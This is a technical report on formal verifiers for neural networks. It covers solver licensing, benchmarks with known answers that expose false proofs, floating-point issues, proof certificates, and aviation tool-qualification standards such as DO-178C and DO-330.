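MATLAB is easier to use than Gurobi in a container on an academic licence. According to MathWorks' *License Requirements for MATLAB on Cloud Platforms*, campus-wide and individual licences already work in containers and on public clouds. A rented virtual machine should keep the same hardware address, because each new address counts towards the number of machines the licence allows.

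MathWorks also offers perpetual licences, which let a company keep the exact release that produced the proofs in a long-lived safety case. This is harder with Gurobi's yearly subscriptions, since rerunning an old proof requires a current subscription. Anyone entitled to a MATLAB release gets its bug and security fixes for free, but moving to newer releases requires paid maintenance. A company that lets maintenance lapse must pay any applicable missed fees, plus 25% of the yearly cost, to resume it.

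MathWorks sells a compiler that turns MATLAB code into a program that runs without MATLAB. A group could use it to give outsiders a working copy of its verifier, but the competition entries for CORA and NNV still list a MATLAB licence.

Engineers who have MATLAB can also use AIVL, MathWorks' own verification library. *NNV3* (2026) compares it with the latest version of NNV. On a small digit-recognition network, both tools proved the network robust on all 25 test images at each size of disturbance. On a set of reinforcement-learning networks, NNV proved more properties and found three more counterexamples. NNV also handles several types of network that AIVL doesn't. For a simple network, a company may still prefer AIVL because MathWorks maintains it.

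### How well free solvers do

The most direct comparison of solvers on verification problems dates from 2017. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* ran the same MILP verifier with three solvers on a small network for recognising digits. With Gurobi, the verifier took an average of 3.52 seconds per image and decided every image. With the free solver Cbc, it took 18.92 seconds and left about 0.5% undecided. With GLPK, it ran out of time on almost 4%.

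HiGHS, the free solver that n2v uses, is newer. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) compares it with Gurobi on a closely related task, finding the inputs that give a trained network its best output. Both solvers led to the same conclusions about which pruning techniques worked best. However, HiGHS fell further behind Gurobi as networks grew, and at 200,000 parameters it came close to the time limit on several problems that Gurobi solved well within it.

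These results suggest that a free solver is adequate for small networks, though slower. The competition can't show this conclusively, because n2v differs from NNV in much more than its solver. nnenum would make a better test because it uses GLPK by default and has offered Gurobi as an option since 2023, so someone could run it on the same problems and change only the solver.

Another way to avoid a commercial solver is to build its most useful techniques into the verifier. GCP-CROWN, part of the α,β-CROWN project, tightens bounds with cutting planes, but it needs CPLEX, a commercial solver from IBM. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) presents a competing method, but its developers couldn't run GCP-CROWN because they had no access to CPLEX. They instead took GCP-CROWN's results from its original paper and inferred that their own method was more accurate, although the time limits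 differed greatly.

BICCOS, which the α,β-CROWN team added in 2024, finds cutting planes without an outside solver. Suppose branch and bound has proved that no counterexample exists with neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off. The verifier can then add the constraint

a₁ − a₂ ≤ 0

to the remaining cases. It rules out a₁ = 1 with a₂ = 0, and also fractional values such as a₁ = 0.8 with a₂ = 0.3, so it tightens the relaxed problem too. The verifier gets such constraints from work it has already done. According to the team, this lets the method scale to large networks without an external MILP solver.

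However, a specialised verifier isn't always faster than Gurobi. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a verifier for attacks that change only a few pixels. The verifier uses Gurobi for cases it can't split further. Runs took ten times as long on average when its developers replaced Gurobi with α,β-CROWN, but they tested this only on their smallest network, where a GPU verifier has the least advantage.

### Upkeep, and answers that change

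Gurobi's customers pay for professional maintenance, which few academic verifiers have. Xintong's *Gurobi presolve mistakenly reports infeasibility for a feasible instance* reports to the company the kind of error that could make a verifier wrongly answer unsat. The fault was in *presolve*, the step that simplifies a problem before the main search, and the company fixed it in version 12.0.3. Leonard's *False positive on second-order cone feasibility problem* reports trouble with an infeasible problem in versions 10.0.3 and 12.0.0, and version 12.0.1 solved it. ReLU verifiers don't normally create second-order cone problems.

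These faults were repaired faster than Marabou's, which was still open a year after its discovery. But the repairs also mean that a Gurobi update can change a verifier's answers even when the verifier's own code stays the same. Anyone who keeps a proof for a safety case should record the solver's version and tolerances along with the verifier's commit, and should rerun the queries that returned unsat when a new solver version corrects a false "infeasible".

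For a company, the price of a licence is probably a smaller problem than being unable to inspect the solver, which also makes the solver harder to qualify for certification. A sensible precaution is to use Gurobi for speed and then repeat the important proofs with a free solver. *FocusBranch* points out that any sound and complete solver would preserve its guarantees, and nnenum and Marabou can already run without Gurobi. If the second solver finds a solution where Gurobi found none, the engineer can run the network on the corresponding input to check whether the counterexample is real. Agreement makes a solver error less likely, but it can't reveal a mistake in the constraints, because both solvers receive the same ones.

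## Tests of whether verifiers give correct answers

A verifier can install cleanly, read the network and finish on time, and still answer unsat when a counterexample exists. Such a *false proof* looks exactly like a correct one. Faults may appear years after the first paper, because developers add support for new layers, the underlying libraries change, and people use the verifier on networks that nobody had tried before. Maintaining a verifier therefore includes repairing these faults and getting the repairs to users.

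Comparing verifiers' results, as the competition does, exposes a false proof only when another verifier finds a counterexample, which is least likely on hard problems. Two benchmarks avoid this problem by using networks built so that the correct answers are known in advance.

### SoundnessBench

*SoundnessBench* consists of small networks trained to contain counterexamples that standard attacks miss. The counterexamples must be hard for attacks to find because many verifiers begin with an attack, and if it succeeded, the verifier would answer sat without running the proof code that needs testing.

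Each network sorts synthetic inputs of 10 to 75 numbers into two classes. For each of ten random inputs, the researchers choose a nearby point x′ that the network should get wrong. Every coordinate of x′ differs from the original by at least 98% of the permitted amount, so x′ lies close to a corner of the permitted region. Training then minimises two penalties together. The first, averaged over the planted points, is essentially

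max(0, f_right(x′) − f_wrong(x′) + 0.01)

where f_right and f_wrong are the network's scores for the correct class and the planted one. It reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01. A larger lead would make the point easier for an attack to find.

The second penalty comes from adversarial training, in which an attack searches each region for inputs that the network gets wrong and the network learns to classify them correctly. The two penalties have conflicting aims, and correcting the newest error tends to bring back older ones. The researchers therefore trained on the inputs found in the last 300 rounds at once. In a trial on four kinds of network, no planted counterexample stayed hidden when they used only the latest input.

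They then attacked every region much harder, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each and a second set of attacks, and discarded the instances where an attack succeeded. This left 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks. The benchmark also has 260 ordinary instances, so that developers can't assume every property fails.

The researchers gave each verifier 100 seconds per instance. An unsat answer on any of the 206 instances is a false proof. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

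| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, 2024 competition version | 10 when splitting on neurons, 7 on inputs | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 when splitting on neurons, 4 on inputs | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 competition version | 29 | Tanh, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 competition version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT, 2024 competition version | 0 | – |

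α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. An average-pooling layer replaces each block of neighbouring values with its average. The library auto_LiRPA, which both verifiers use, assumed that each block starts where the previous one ends. When a network's blocks were spaced differently, the library computed wrong bounds without any warning. Anyone who had checked one verifier against the other could have found them agreeing on the same false proof.

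The library's developers used the test cases to fix the fault, and both verifiers have adopted the fix. *SoundnessBench* doesn't give a date for the fix, but α,β-CROWN's 2024 competition version had the fault, so the fix probably came after that summer.

The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown, though its developers again suspect the way it works with Gurobi. The 2024 version gave no false proofs, but it couldn't read the transformers, and nobody has explained why the errors on the tanh network disappeared.

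Passing SoundnessBench is fairly weak evidence that a verifier is sound. The researchers deliberately introduced faults into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large a fault had to be before the benchmark exposed it. On four networks, neither verifier gave a false proof until the researchers shrank the bounds by between 26% and 50%, or made it skip at least 38% of cases at random during branch and bound.

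The benchmark also needs maintenance, because newer attacks may find its hidden counterexamples. For the 2026 competition, the α,β-CROWN team proposed a new version with 60 instances. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples to 45 of them and vibecheck to 39, so for the leading tools the benchmark now tests how well they find counterexamples more than whether their proofs are correct.

### Who receives a fix

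The pooling fix reached users because people still maintained auto_LiRPA and both verifiers. If someone found a similar fault in ERAN or VeriNet today, there might be nobody to release a corrected version. Lock files and containers also preserve faults. α,β-CROWN's 2024 competition repository can reproduce that year's results exactly only if it keeps the faulty code.

Published results are harder to correct than software. In *SoundnessBench*, α,β-CROWN appears to prove 75% of the ordinary average-pooling instances, and the 2023 version of Marabou appears to prove all of the vision-transformer ones, but the paper warns in a footnote that these results are probably unsound. Anyone who used them as a baseline without the warning would set a target that a sound verifier might never reach. Older papers that used the same versions lack this warning because nobody knew about the faults when those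 papers were published.

### SAT ReLU

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the SAT ReLU benchmark from logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a list of clauses about true-or-false variables, such as "p or not q", and a solution is an assignment that makes every clause true. Manino generated 50 puzzles that have a solution and 50 that don't, with 2 to 100 variables each, and turned each puzzle into a network.

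The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, a single hidden layer and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 only if every clause is true, and the second is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. Ladner and colleagues don't give the formulas, but simple ones would work. For example, the clause "p or not q" can become ReLU(q − p), which is 1 when p = 0 and q = 1, the only assignment that makes the clause false, and 0 for the other three. To check that p is 0 or 1, the network can use p − ReLU(2p − 1), which is 0 at those two values and positive in between. The verifier must decide whether the first output can be at least 1 while the second is at most 0, so the correct answer is sat exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

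α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 instances in 2026. This is good evidence that they handle ReLUs and case splitting correctly. It would not have exposed the pooling fault, though, since these networks contain no pooling layers. The competition's scoring didn't yet use the known answers either, although the organisers plan to explore this. It made no difference in 2026, because several tools found all 50 counterexamples.

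### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

The organisers publish one count per tool of "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. This count combines three failures. A tool may give a false proof, which is the only one of the three that makes a verifier unsound. It may raise a *false alarm* by reporting a counterexample to a property that holds. Or it may correctly report that a property fails but omit the counterexample or give an invalid one, perhaps because of a mistake in writing the file.

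The published totals narrow down some of the cases:

| Tool | Count | Where | What the answers could have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks | Probably mostly invalid counterexamples |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench | On safeNLP, at most 28 false alarms |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere | Mostly unclear |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | Unclear |
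| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on ACAS Xu | 3 false alarms; 7 false proofs or invalid counterexamples |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation (cGAN) | Probably false proofs |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | False proof or invalid counterexample |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | Unclear |

On safeNLP, a set of sentence classifiers, the two leading tools solved all 1,080 instances and found that 418 properties hold and 662 fail. NeuralSAT correctly proved 390 of the 418, so at most 28 of its 86 penalties were for false alarms about properties that hold. The remaining penalties, at least 58, were for properties that fail, where NeuralSAT gave either a false proof or an invalid counterexample.

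Invalid counterexamples are a plausible cause of the penalties. The organisers tightened their checks in 2026, and NeuralSAT's entry lists the same commit as in 2025, so its code may have been written for the old checks. nnenum also lost most of its points on safeNLP. Each tool's result files are public, and its answers on the penalised instances could settle the question.

All 46 of Agate's penalties on ACAS Xu were on properties that do not hold, and none of its counterexamples passed the check on any benchmark, which is consistent with the bug its author reported. SobolBox answered all 21 image-generation instances, and both of its penalties were on properties that do not hold. These are probably false proofs, because SobolBox bases its unsat answers on sampling.

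The counts also miss any false proof that no other tool refuted. In 2026 ACT returned unsat on all 200 vision-transformer instances, as the faulty 2023 version of Marabou had, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 123 and vibecheck 111. The benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because they removed instances where an attack found a counterexample. ACT's answers could still be correct, and it has a safeguard that runs sample inputs through the network and checks that the values stay within the computed bounds.

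ACT's result also lowered every other tool's score on that benchmark, because scores are relative to the best tool's. α,β-CROWN got 61.5 points instead of 100. Removing ACT's answers would not change any tool's overall ranking. A better check would be to run ACT on SoundnessBench's two small vision transformers, each with ten hidden counterexamples.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Even a verifier with no bugs can prove something false about the deployed network, because most proofs ignore rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives an example with SoftSign, an activation function defined as x / (|x| + 1). With real numbers, SoftSign provably never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, raising the input from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994.

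The order of operations can also change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) is 0, because −99,999,999 is rounded to −100,000,000. Different processors and libraries add up a layer's values in different orders, and an ONNX file doesn't specify the order. The same trained network can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines.

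One alternative is to verify the network's C code with tools that model floating-point arithmetic. Manino and four colleagues tested eight such software verifiers on 912 small programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so they are far too unreliable to replace neural network verifiers at present. Manino's group also reran versions of one tool, ESBMC, going back to 2018, and found that its performance sometimes fell from one version to the next, which is a good reason to rerun a benchmark with known answers after each update.

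#### The competition's rule for counterexamples

Rounding also makes it harder to decide whether a counterexample is valid. Before 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by up to a small tolerance. This slightly changed the problem, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct.

Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input has to satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers run the network on that input in their fixed version of ONNX Runtime, on the CPU of the machine type that the team chose, and compare the output with the property. If the output satisfies the counterexample condition exactly, the counterexample is correct. If the output misses the condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the organisers class the counterexample as "correct with tolerance", which earns full points but can't count against a tool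 that answered unsat.

In the toy network, the property y < 2.00001 holds because y never exceeds 2. A tool might report the input (1, 0), where y = 2, as a counterexample. Because y is only 0.00001 below the threshold, the tool gets full points, the same as a tool that correctly proves the property. If it reported (1.00001, 0) instead, y would be above the threshold, but the answer would count as wrong because x₁ would exceed its limit of 1.

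Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It prevents a tolerance from causing a true property to be judged false, and it doesn't penalize tools for tiny differences in arithmetic. But ONNX Runtime also rounds, so the verdict still depends on the software, even though fixing the version makes it repeatable.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

A verifier can support an unsat answer with a *certificate*, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. Omri Isac and colleagues added certificates to Marabou in 2022, using the Farkas lemma, a result about linear inequalities.

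The toy network with the property y < 3.5 is small enough to show the idea. When both ReLUs are active, y = 2x₁. A counterexample would have to satisfy x₁ ≤ 1 and 2x₁ ≥ 3.5, or, with everything moved to one side,

- 1 − x₁ ≥ 0
- 2x₁ − 3.5 ≥ 0

Multiplying the first inequality by 2 and adding the second gives

2(1 − x₁) + (2x₁ − 3.5) = −1.5

Any solution would make the left side at least zero, but it equals −1.5 for every x₁, so there is no solution. The certificate for this case is the multipliers 2 and 1. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, and Marabou's LP solver can produce them as it works.

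A full certificate is a tree in which each branching point records a split and each end point holds the multipliers for one case. The toy network's tree has three end points, for the cases where the first ReLU is inactive, only the second is inactive, and both are active. The checker confirms that the splits cover every possibility and that each set of multipliers gives a contradiction. It doesn't have to search, so its code can be far shorter than Marabou's.

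Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, so it could contain the same kinds of error as the verifier. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues present a second checker, written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. They also used Imandra to prove that if the checker accepts a certificate, the constraints have no solution. The checker uses exact arithmetic, so rounding can't affect its result.

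They tested it on two sets of small networks, and it accepted every certificate:

| | Collision avoidance | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates checked | 276 | 180 |
| Average time for Marabou to prove the property | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average time for the C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average time for the Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

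Checking took nearly five times as long as finding the proof. That would be acceptable for a safety case with a few important properties, but the networks tested were tiny, and the test left out certificates of 5 MB or more. The researchers also had to switch off some of the techniques that help Marabou handle larger problems, because they had not yet proved the part of the checker that handles them correct. The checker can't yet be used for networks with sigmoid or softmax functions, because Marabou doesn't produce certificates for the approximations they require.

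A certificate covers only the constraints Marabou generated. If Marabou parsed one of the property's limits incorrectly, it could produce a valid certificate for the wrong problem. The certificate also describes a network that computes with real numbers, so the gap between the proof and the deployed program remains. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend the guarantee back towards the original specification, for example one written in Vehicle.

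The competition doesn't require certificates yet, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal. Requiring them would create a lot of work for the teams, but it would settle cases such as ACT's vision-transformer results without anyone having to find a counterexample.

#### Proving part of the verifier correct

Another approach is to prove the verifier's code correct once, instead of checking its answers after every run. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this for one component of VERAPAK, a verifier written in Python. The component cuts an input region into smaller boxes. If it lost a box, VERAPAK could declare a region safe without having examined all of it. The paper uses the verification language Dafny to prove that the boxes always cover the original region and that the cutting eventually stops.

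Their proof is about a model of the component that uses real numbers, while the Python code uses floating-point numbers. They test whether the two match by running the code on many generated inputs. VERAPAK also passes each box to another verifier, such as ERAN, whose answers need their own guarantee. If someone changes the Python code, they must also update the model for the proof to cover the new version. A certificate avoids that problem because the checker doesn't depend on how the verifier found the proof.

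### Would a certificate outlive its verifier?

A Marabou certificate could plausibly still be checked after Marabou itself no longer runs. It consists of a table of numbers, a tree of splits and lists of multipliers, and checking it requires only basic arithmetic, without a GPU, PyTorch or a Gurobi licence. The Imandra checker depends on software from a single company, but Desmartin and colleagues point out that others could repeat the work in provers such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq. Rewriting a short checker from its published description should also be much easier than reviving an old verifier.

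Whoever keeps the certificate would need to keep the original network, the property and a description of the file format with it. They would also need to confirm that the certificate's constraints match that network, which currently means trusting Marabou's translation or writing another.

The certificate would preserve only the answer for the old network. Retraining changes the weights and therefore the constraints, so the engineer needs a new certificate and a verifier that still runs to produce it.

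## What safety certification asks of a verification tool

A proof helps get a system approved only if the approving authority accepts the tool that produced it. Aviation has especially detailed rules on this. They predate neural network verifiers but already cover faults discovered years later and updates that change a result.

### Which tools need qualification

Developers of airborne software usually follow DO-178C, a standard from December 2011. It sets objectives, such as checking that source code conforms to the project's coding rules. More objectives apply at higher software levels, such as level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, than at lower ones, such as level D, for software whose failure would have minor effects. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the standard as one way, though not the only one, to comply with its regulations, according to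 its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The FAA keeps this guidance closely aligned with that of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

Tool qualification shows the certification authority that a tool is dependable enough for its output to replace other checks. According to Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing avionics software, a team has to qualify an automated tool if it uses the tool to meet a DO-178C objective and nobody verifies the output. Qualification is meant to give confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the work the tool replaces, according to DO-178C as quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*.

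Under this rule, a team could use a verifier's sat answer without qualifying the verifier, because the team can check the counterexample directly. It normally can't check an unsat answer this way.

DO-178C has three criteria for how a team uses a tool. Together with the software level, they determine the tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
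|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: its output becomes part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: it could miss an error, and the team relies on it to drop or reduce other work too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: it could miss an error, and the team claims only what the tool checked | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

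A verifier doesn't change the network, so criterion 1 doesn't apply. Criterion 3 applies if a team uses an unsat answer only to show that the network has the stated property. If the team also uses the answer to justify skipping some later tests, criterion 2 applies. Criterion 2 can be stricter because DO-178C relies on several successive checks to catch errors, and the team is removing one of them (Pothon, 2013, *DO-330/ED-215*).

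### What the user of a verifier would have to do

DO-330, a companion standard on tool qualification, sets out the duties at each level. At TQL-5 a team can qualify a tool without any data from its developers, as Pothon points out. This helps anyone who wants to use an academic verifier, because few university groups keep the development records that an aviation supplier would.

The team first writes down what it needs the tool to do. One requirement might be that the verifier returns unsat for a fully connected ReLU network only if no allowed input breaks the property. The team then installs the verifier on the machine where it will run, tests it there against the requirements, and confirms that the requirements cover everything the team wants to claim. Benchmarks with known answers, such as SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, would make good tests. The team also has to identify and archive the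 exact version of the verifier, and someone has to check that the team followed its plan.

At every level, the team must also analyse the tool's known problems. For example, a team whose network has no pooling layers could record the fault in auto_LiRPA's average pooling, explain why it doesn't matter and carry on. Pothon concedes that the analysis may be difficult without information from the developers. It is harder still for a verifier whose development has stopped, since its list of known problems may be short only because nobody is looking for new ones.

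TQL-4 requires much more. The tool's requirements must describe every function and give details of the tool's architecture, and someone must verify that the tool meets them. Doing this afterwards for α,β-CROWN would be a large job because successive students extended it with almost every paper. A team that can't produce the data can still qualify the tool at TQL-5 and make the smaller claim. The team could later use a record of the tool's performance in service to argue for TQL-4.

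Qualification applies to one system, so a team must make the case again for each new project, although it can reuse much of the data. The team can reuse a qualified tool if the version, requirements and environment are all the same and the new project does not need a higher qualification level. If only the environment changes, for example because of a new workstation, the user can assess the effect without the developers. If the tool itself changes, the team must work out which checks to repeat.

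For software developed with formal methods, the FAA also expects applicants to follow a supplement, DO-333, which requires them to justify that each analysis method is sound. That requirement would rule out SobolBox's unsat answers. A team whose verifier ignores rounding would also have to explain why that is acceptable.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, similarly requires an assessment of whether a fault in a tool could introduce an error or leave one undetected, and how likely someone is to notice. The assessment places the tool at one of three confidence levels, and a tool at the lowest level needs no qualification. A good second check on a verifier's answers can therefore reduce the qualification work.

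IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial systems, also sorts tools into three classes, as Ibrahim and Durak explain in a survey of tool qualification. T1 tools produce nothing that ends up in the executable code. T2 tools, such as verifiers, can miss an error but can't create one, while T3 tools, such as compilers, can.

### Guidance for machine learning is unfinished

Qualifying the verifier would be only part of the work, because DO-178C was not designed for neural networks. For example, it expects tests to exercise the whole structure of the code, but a single test can exercise every neuron in a network to some degree, giving 100% coverage while showing very little. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, lists this among several reasons why authorities need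 new kinds of evidence.

The main documents stood as follows in late 2026:

| Document | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | AI that assists people or works with them |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Consultation ended on 12 August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
| EASA's first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026; replies still pending in September | General requirements for trustworthy AI |
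| ED-324/ARP6983, a joint European and US industry standard | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Networks trained offline on labelled data, up to level C |
| FAA Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance | Published in 2024 | A strategy for approving AI step by step |

EASA's concept papers are guidance for early applicants, and its binding rules will take longer. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. ED-324 has also been delayed. In August 2025, its committee was working through about 1,800 comments and aiming for June 2026, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). By December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* gave the target as 31 December, with supporting papers to follow in mid-2027.

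The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose level D software and left every decision to the pilot so that a mistake would do little harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA and Collins agreed on a way to show compliance. The initial proposal described the network's design, training data and test results.

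None of this guidance seems to name a verifier whose proofs an authority will accept. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe formal analysis of networks as one of several methods that EASA is still exploring. A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), concludes that assurance and certification both need significant advances.

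The limit to level C happens to help academic verifiers, because at levels C and D a verifier needs only TQL-5, which doesn't require the developers' records. This holds even if the team uses the verifier's proofs to reduce other work. It assumes that authorities keep using DO-178C's table for machine-learning projects. EASA, too, will at first exclude machine-learning components at levels A and B.

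### ForMuLA and other industrial trials

EASA and Collins tried formal methods on a real aviation problem in a joint project, ForMuLA. They published the report in April 2023. The network estimated the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings, for use in ground maintenance. EASA reports in its summary that formal methods could assess a network's stability, its robustness and whether it behaves as intended. EASA's concept paper includes certification objectives on all three.

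But EASA concluded that the tools' scalability and applicability needed further development, and the report doesn't recommend any particular tool. Scale may be less of an obstacle for small networks like this one, since at least three verifiers solved every instance of the 2026 competition benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft equipment. The competition doesn't test, however, whether a verifier has the documentation and stable releases that an aviation supplier needs.

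Aircraft makers have used academic verifiers. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (2021) applied Venus to two systems developed by Boeing, to find either the conditions under which they operate safely or counterexamples. Venus, from Imperial College London, last entered the competition in 2021.

A 2023 study used Marabou on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. It found that the aircraft always turned away, as expected, from an intruder that was dangerously close and flying in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Marabou was in active development at the time, mostly by university researchers.

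Collins has remained interested. In the talk *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu addressed a mismatch between aircraft and verifiers. The conditions a system is designed to operate in rarely form a simple box of independent limits. Liu proposed approximating them with a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains a set of points. Leading verifiers can handle this shape directly.

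These studies are good evidence that academic verifiers can answer questions that engineers care about, but none of them was a certification approval, and no published certification seems to rely on an academic verifier's unsat answer. A company can run a study once with whatever version of the verifier works that month, so a successful study doesn't show that the company could repeat the analysis years later.

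### A collision-avoidance claim that rests on one answer

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that its ACAS Xu network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and closing. Its evidence is one unsat answer for property 3 of the ACAS Xu benchmark. Collision-avoidance software would probably be above level C, which the first edition of ED-324 doesn't cover. The manufacturer would then have to agree on an approach with the authority.

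The verifier's answer covers less than the claim. In the ACAS Xu benchmark, property 3 applies only to intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. ACAS Xu also has 45 networks for different situations, and each answer covers only one of them.

The property file doesn't contain distances in feet, either. Ordinary code scales each measurement before the network receives it. For a distance of ρ feet, the input is

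x = (ρ − 19,791) / 60,261

so the range from 1,500 to 1,800 feet becomes roughly −0.3035 to −0.2986. The verifier works only with the scaled numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this separation between the real problem and the network's numbers the "embedding gap". If the aircraft's software scales the distance differently, the proof can be perfectly correct and still cover the wrong situations.

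To let someone else repeat and examine the proof, the manufacturer would have to keep at least the following:

| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Network | The ONNX file with a checksum, the trained weights and the export script |
| Scaling | The constants and code that convert measurements into inputs |
| Property | The VNN-LIB file, its format version and the requirement in plain words |
| Verifier | The source code at one commit, the settings and a container image |
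| Solver | The installer, version number and tolerances |
| Framework | The versions of Python, PyTorch and CUDA, with copies of the packages |
| Hardware | Details of the processor, graphics card and driver, and a tested way to run without the card |
| Licence | The terms, and either a key that will still work or a plan for renewing it |
| Result | The full log, any certificate and the analysis of known problems |

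The manufacturer also needs evidence that the network on the aircraft matches the ONNX file. The onboard program may come from a different converter and round differently, so at a minimum the team should compare the outputs of the two versions on many inputs. That comparison can reveal a conversion error but can't prove that the two versions always agree.

### Retraining the network ten years later

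Suppose the manufacturer retrains the network in 2036 with new flight data. The old unsat answer no longer applies, so the team has to prove the property again, with either the archived verifier or a current one.

If the team uses the archived verifier, it should first repeat the 2026 proof to confirm that the restored installation works. The computer will almost certainly be different, but under DO-330 the team itself can assess that change. If the old GPU code doesn't run on a 2036 graphics card, a network this small can probably run on a CPU. The team also has to review any faults discovered in the past ten years. It can't use the archived verifier if the new network contains an operator that the verifier doesn't support.

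A current verifier will probably be faster and read newer files, but the team would have to qualify it from the beginning. The team should also run the new verifier on the 2026 network. If the verifier finds a counterexample, either the old proof was wrong or the two tools interpreted the problem differently, and aircraft already in service may be affected. This check is a good reason to keep the old network file after replacing the network.

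Reusing the old property file could cause a subtler mistake. If the new training data changed the first constant in the scaling formula from 19,791 to 25,000, the numbers −0.3035 and −0.2986 would correspond to about 6,700 and 7,000 feet. A verifier would still accept the file and might well return unsat, but that result would not apply to an intruder 1,500 feet away. Generating the property file from the requirement and the current scaling constants would prevent this.

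Retraining can also make a provable property false, or leave the verifier unable to decide it in the time available. A project that depends on the proof should leave time to train the network again, or have a different form of evidence ready.

### Research instruments or certification tools?

Some disappointment with academic verifiers comes from judging them by a standard their developers never promised to meet. A doctoral student has little reason to write tool requirements or keep a list of known problems for ten years. Marabou's BSD licence, like most open-source licences, provides the software without warranty. On this view, a company that builds a safety case on such a program has chosen to take on its maintenance, and has no grounds to complain if the student graduates and stops maintaining it.

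Yet researchers often describe their work in terms that suggest more. Ladner and colleagues open the 2026 competition report by describing formal guarantees as "essential for certification and reliability" in safety-critical applications. Researchers also use "certification" to mean proving a property of a network, with no authority involved. A tutorial given at Airbus, *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, covers static analysis techniques for such proofs. A manager who reads that a verifier "certifies" networks may not know that specialists use the word in this sense.

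The first view is fair about who should do the qualification work, but vague claims about soundness are still a problem because they mislead other researchers too. Developers could answer most of the second objection by publishing a page that lists the supported operators and any known wrong answers, and says whether the proofs account for rounding. PyRAT's team already documents some of this for rounding.

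### Choosing how to use a verifier

The least risky option is to use verifiers only to find faults. The team keeps all its usual tests and treats each confirmed counterexample as a bug report. This works with a verifier that is unmaintained or even unsound, and it already worked in the Boeing study with Marabou. But the team can't claim a run that finds no counterexample as proof that the network is correct.

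A team that wants to use the proofs could qualify one version of a verifier. This is realistic at TQL-5 for a small network that rarely changes, particularly if someone on the team can read the code. However, TQL-5 relies mainly on tests under normal conditions, which could easily miss a rare false proof. Freezing the version also means the team must repeat part of the qualification to receive fixes.

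Running two verifiers gives some protection against false proofs. Suppose each produces a false proof on one query in a thousand. If the errors are independent, both verifiers will be wrong on about one query in a million. But if a tenth of each verifier's false proofs come from a library they share, both will be wrong on about one query in ten thousand, which is a hundred times as often. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would be a poor pair because both use auto_LiRPA.

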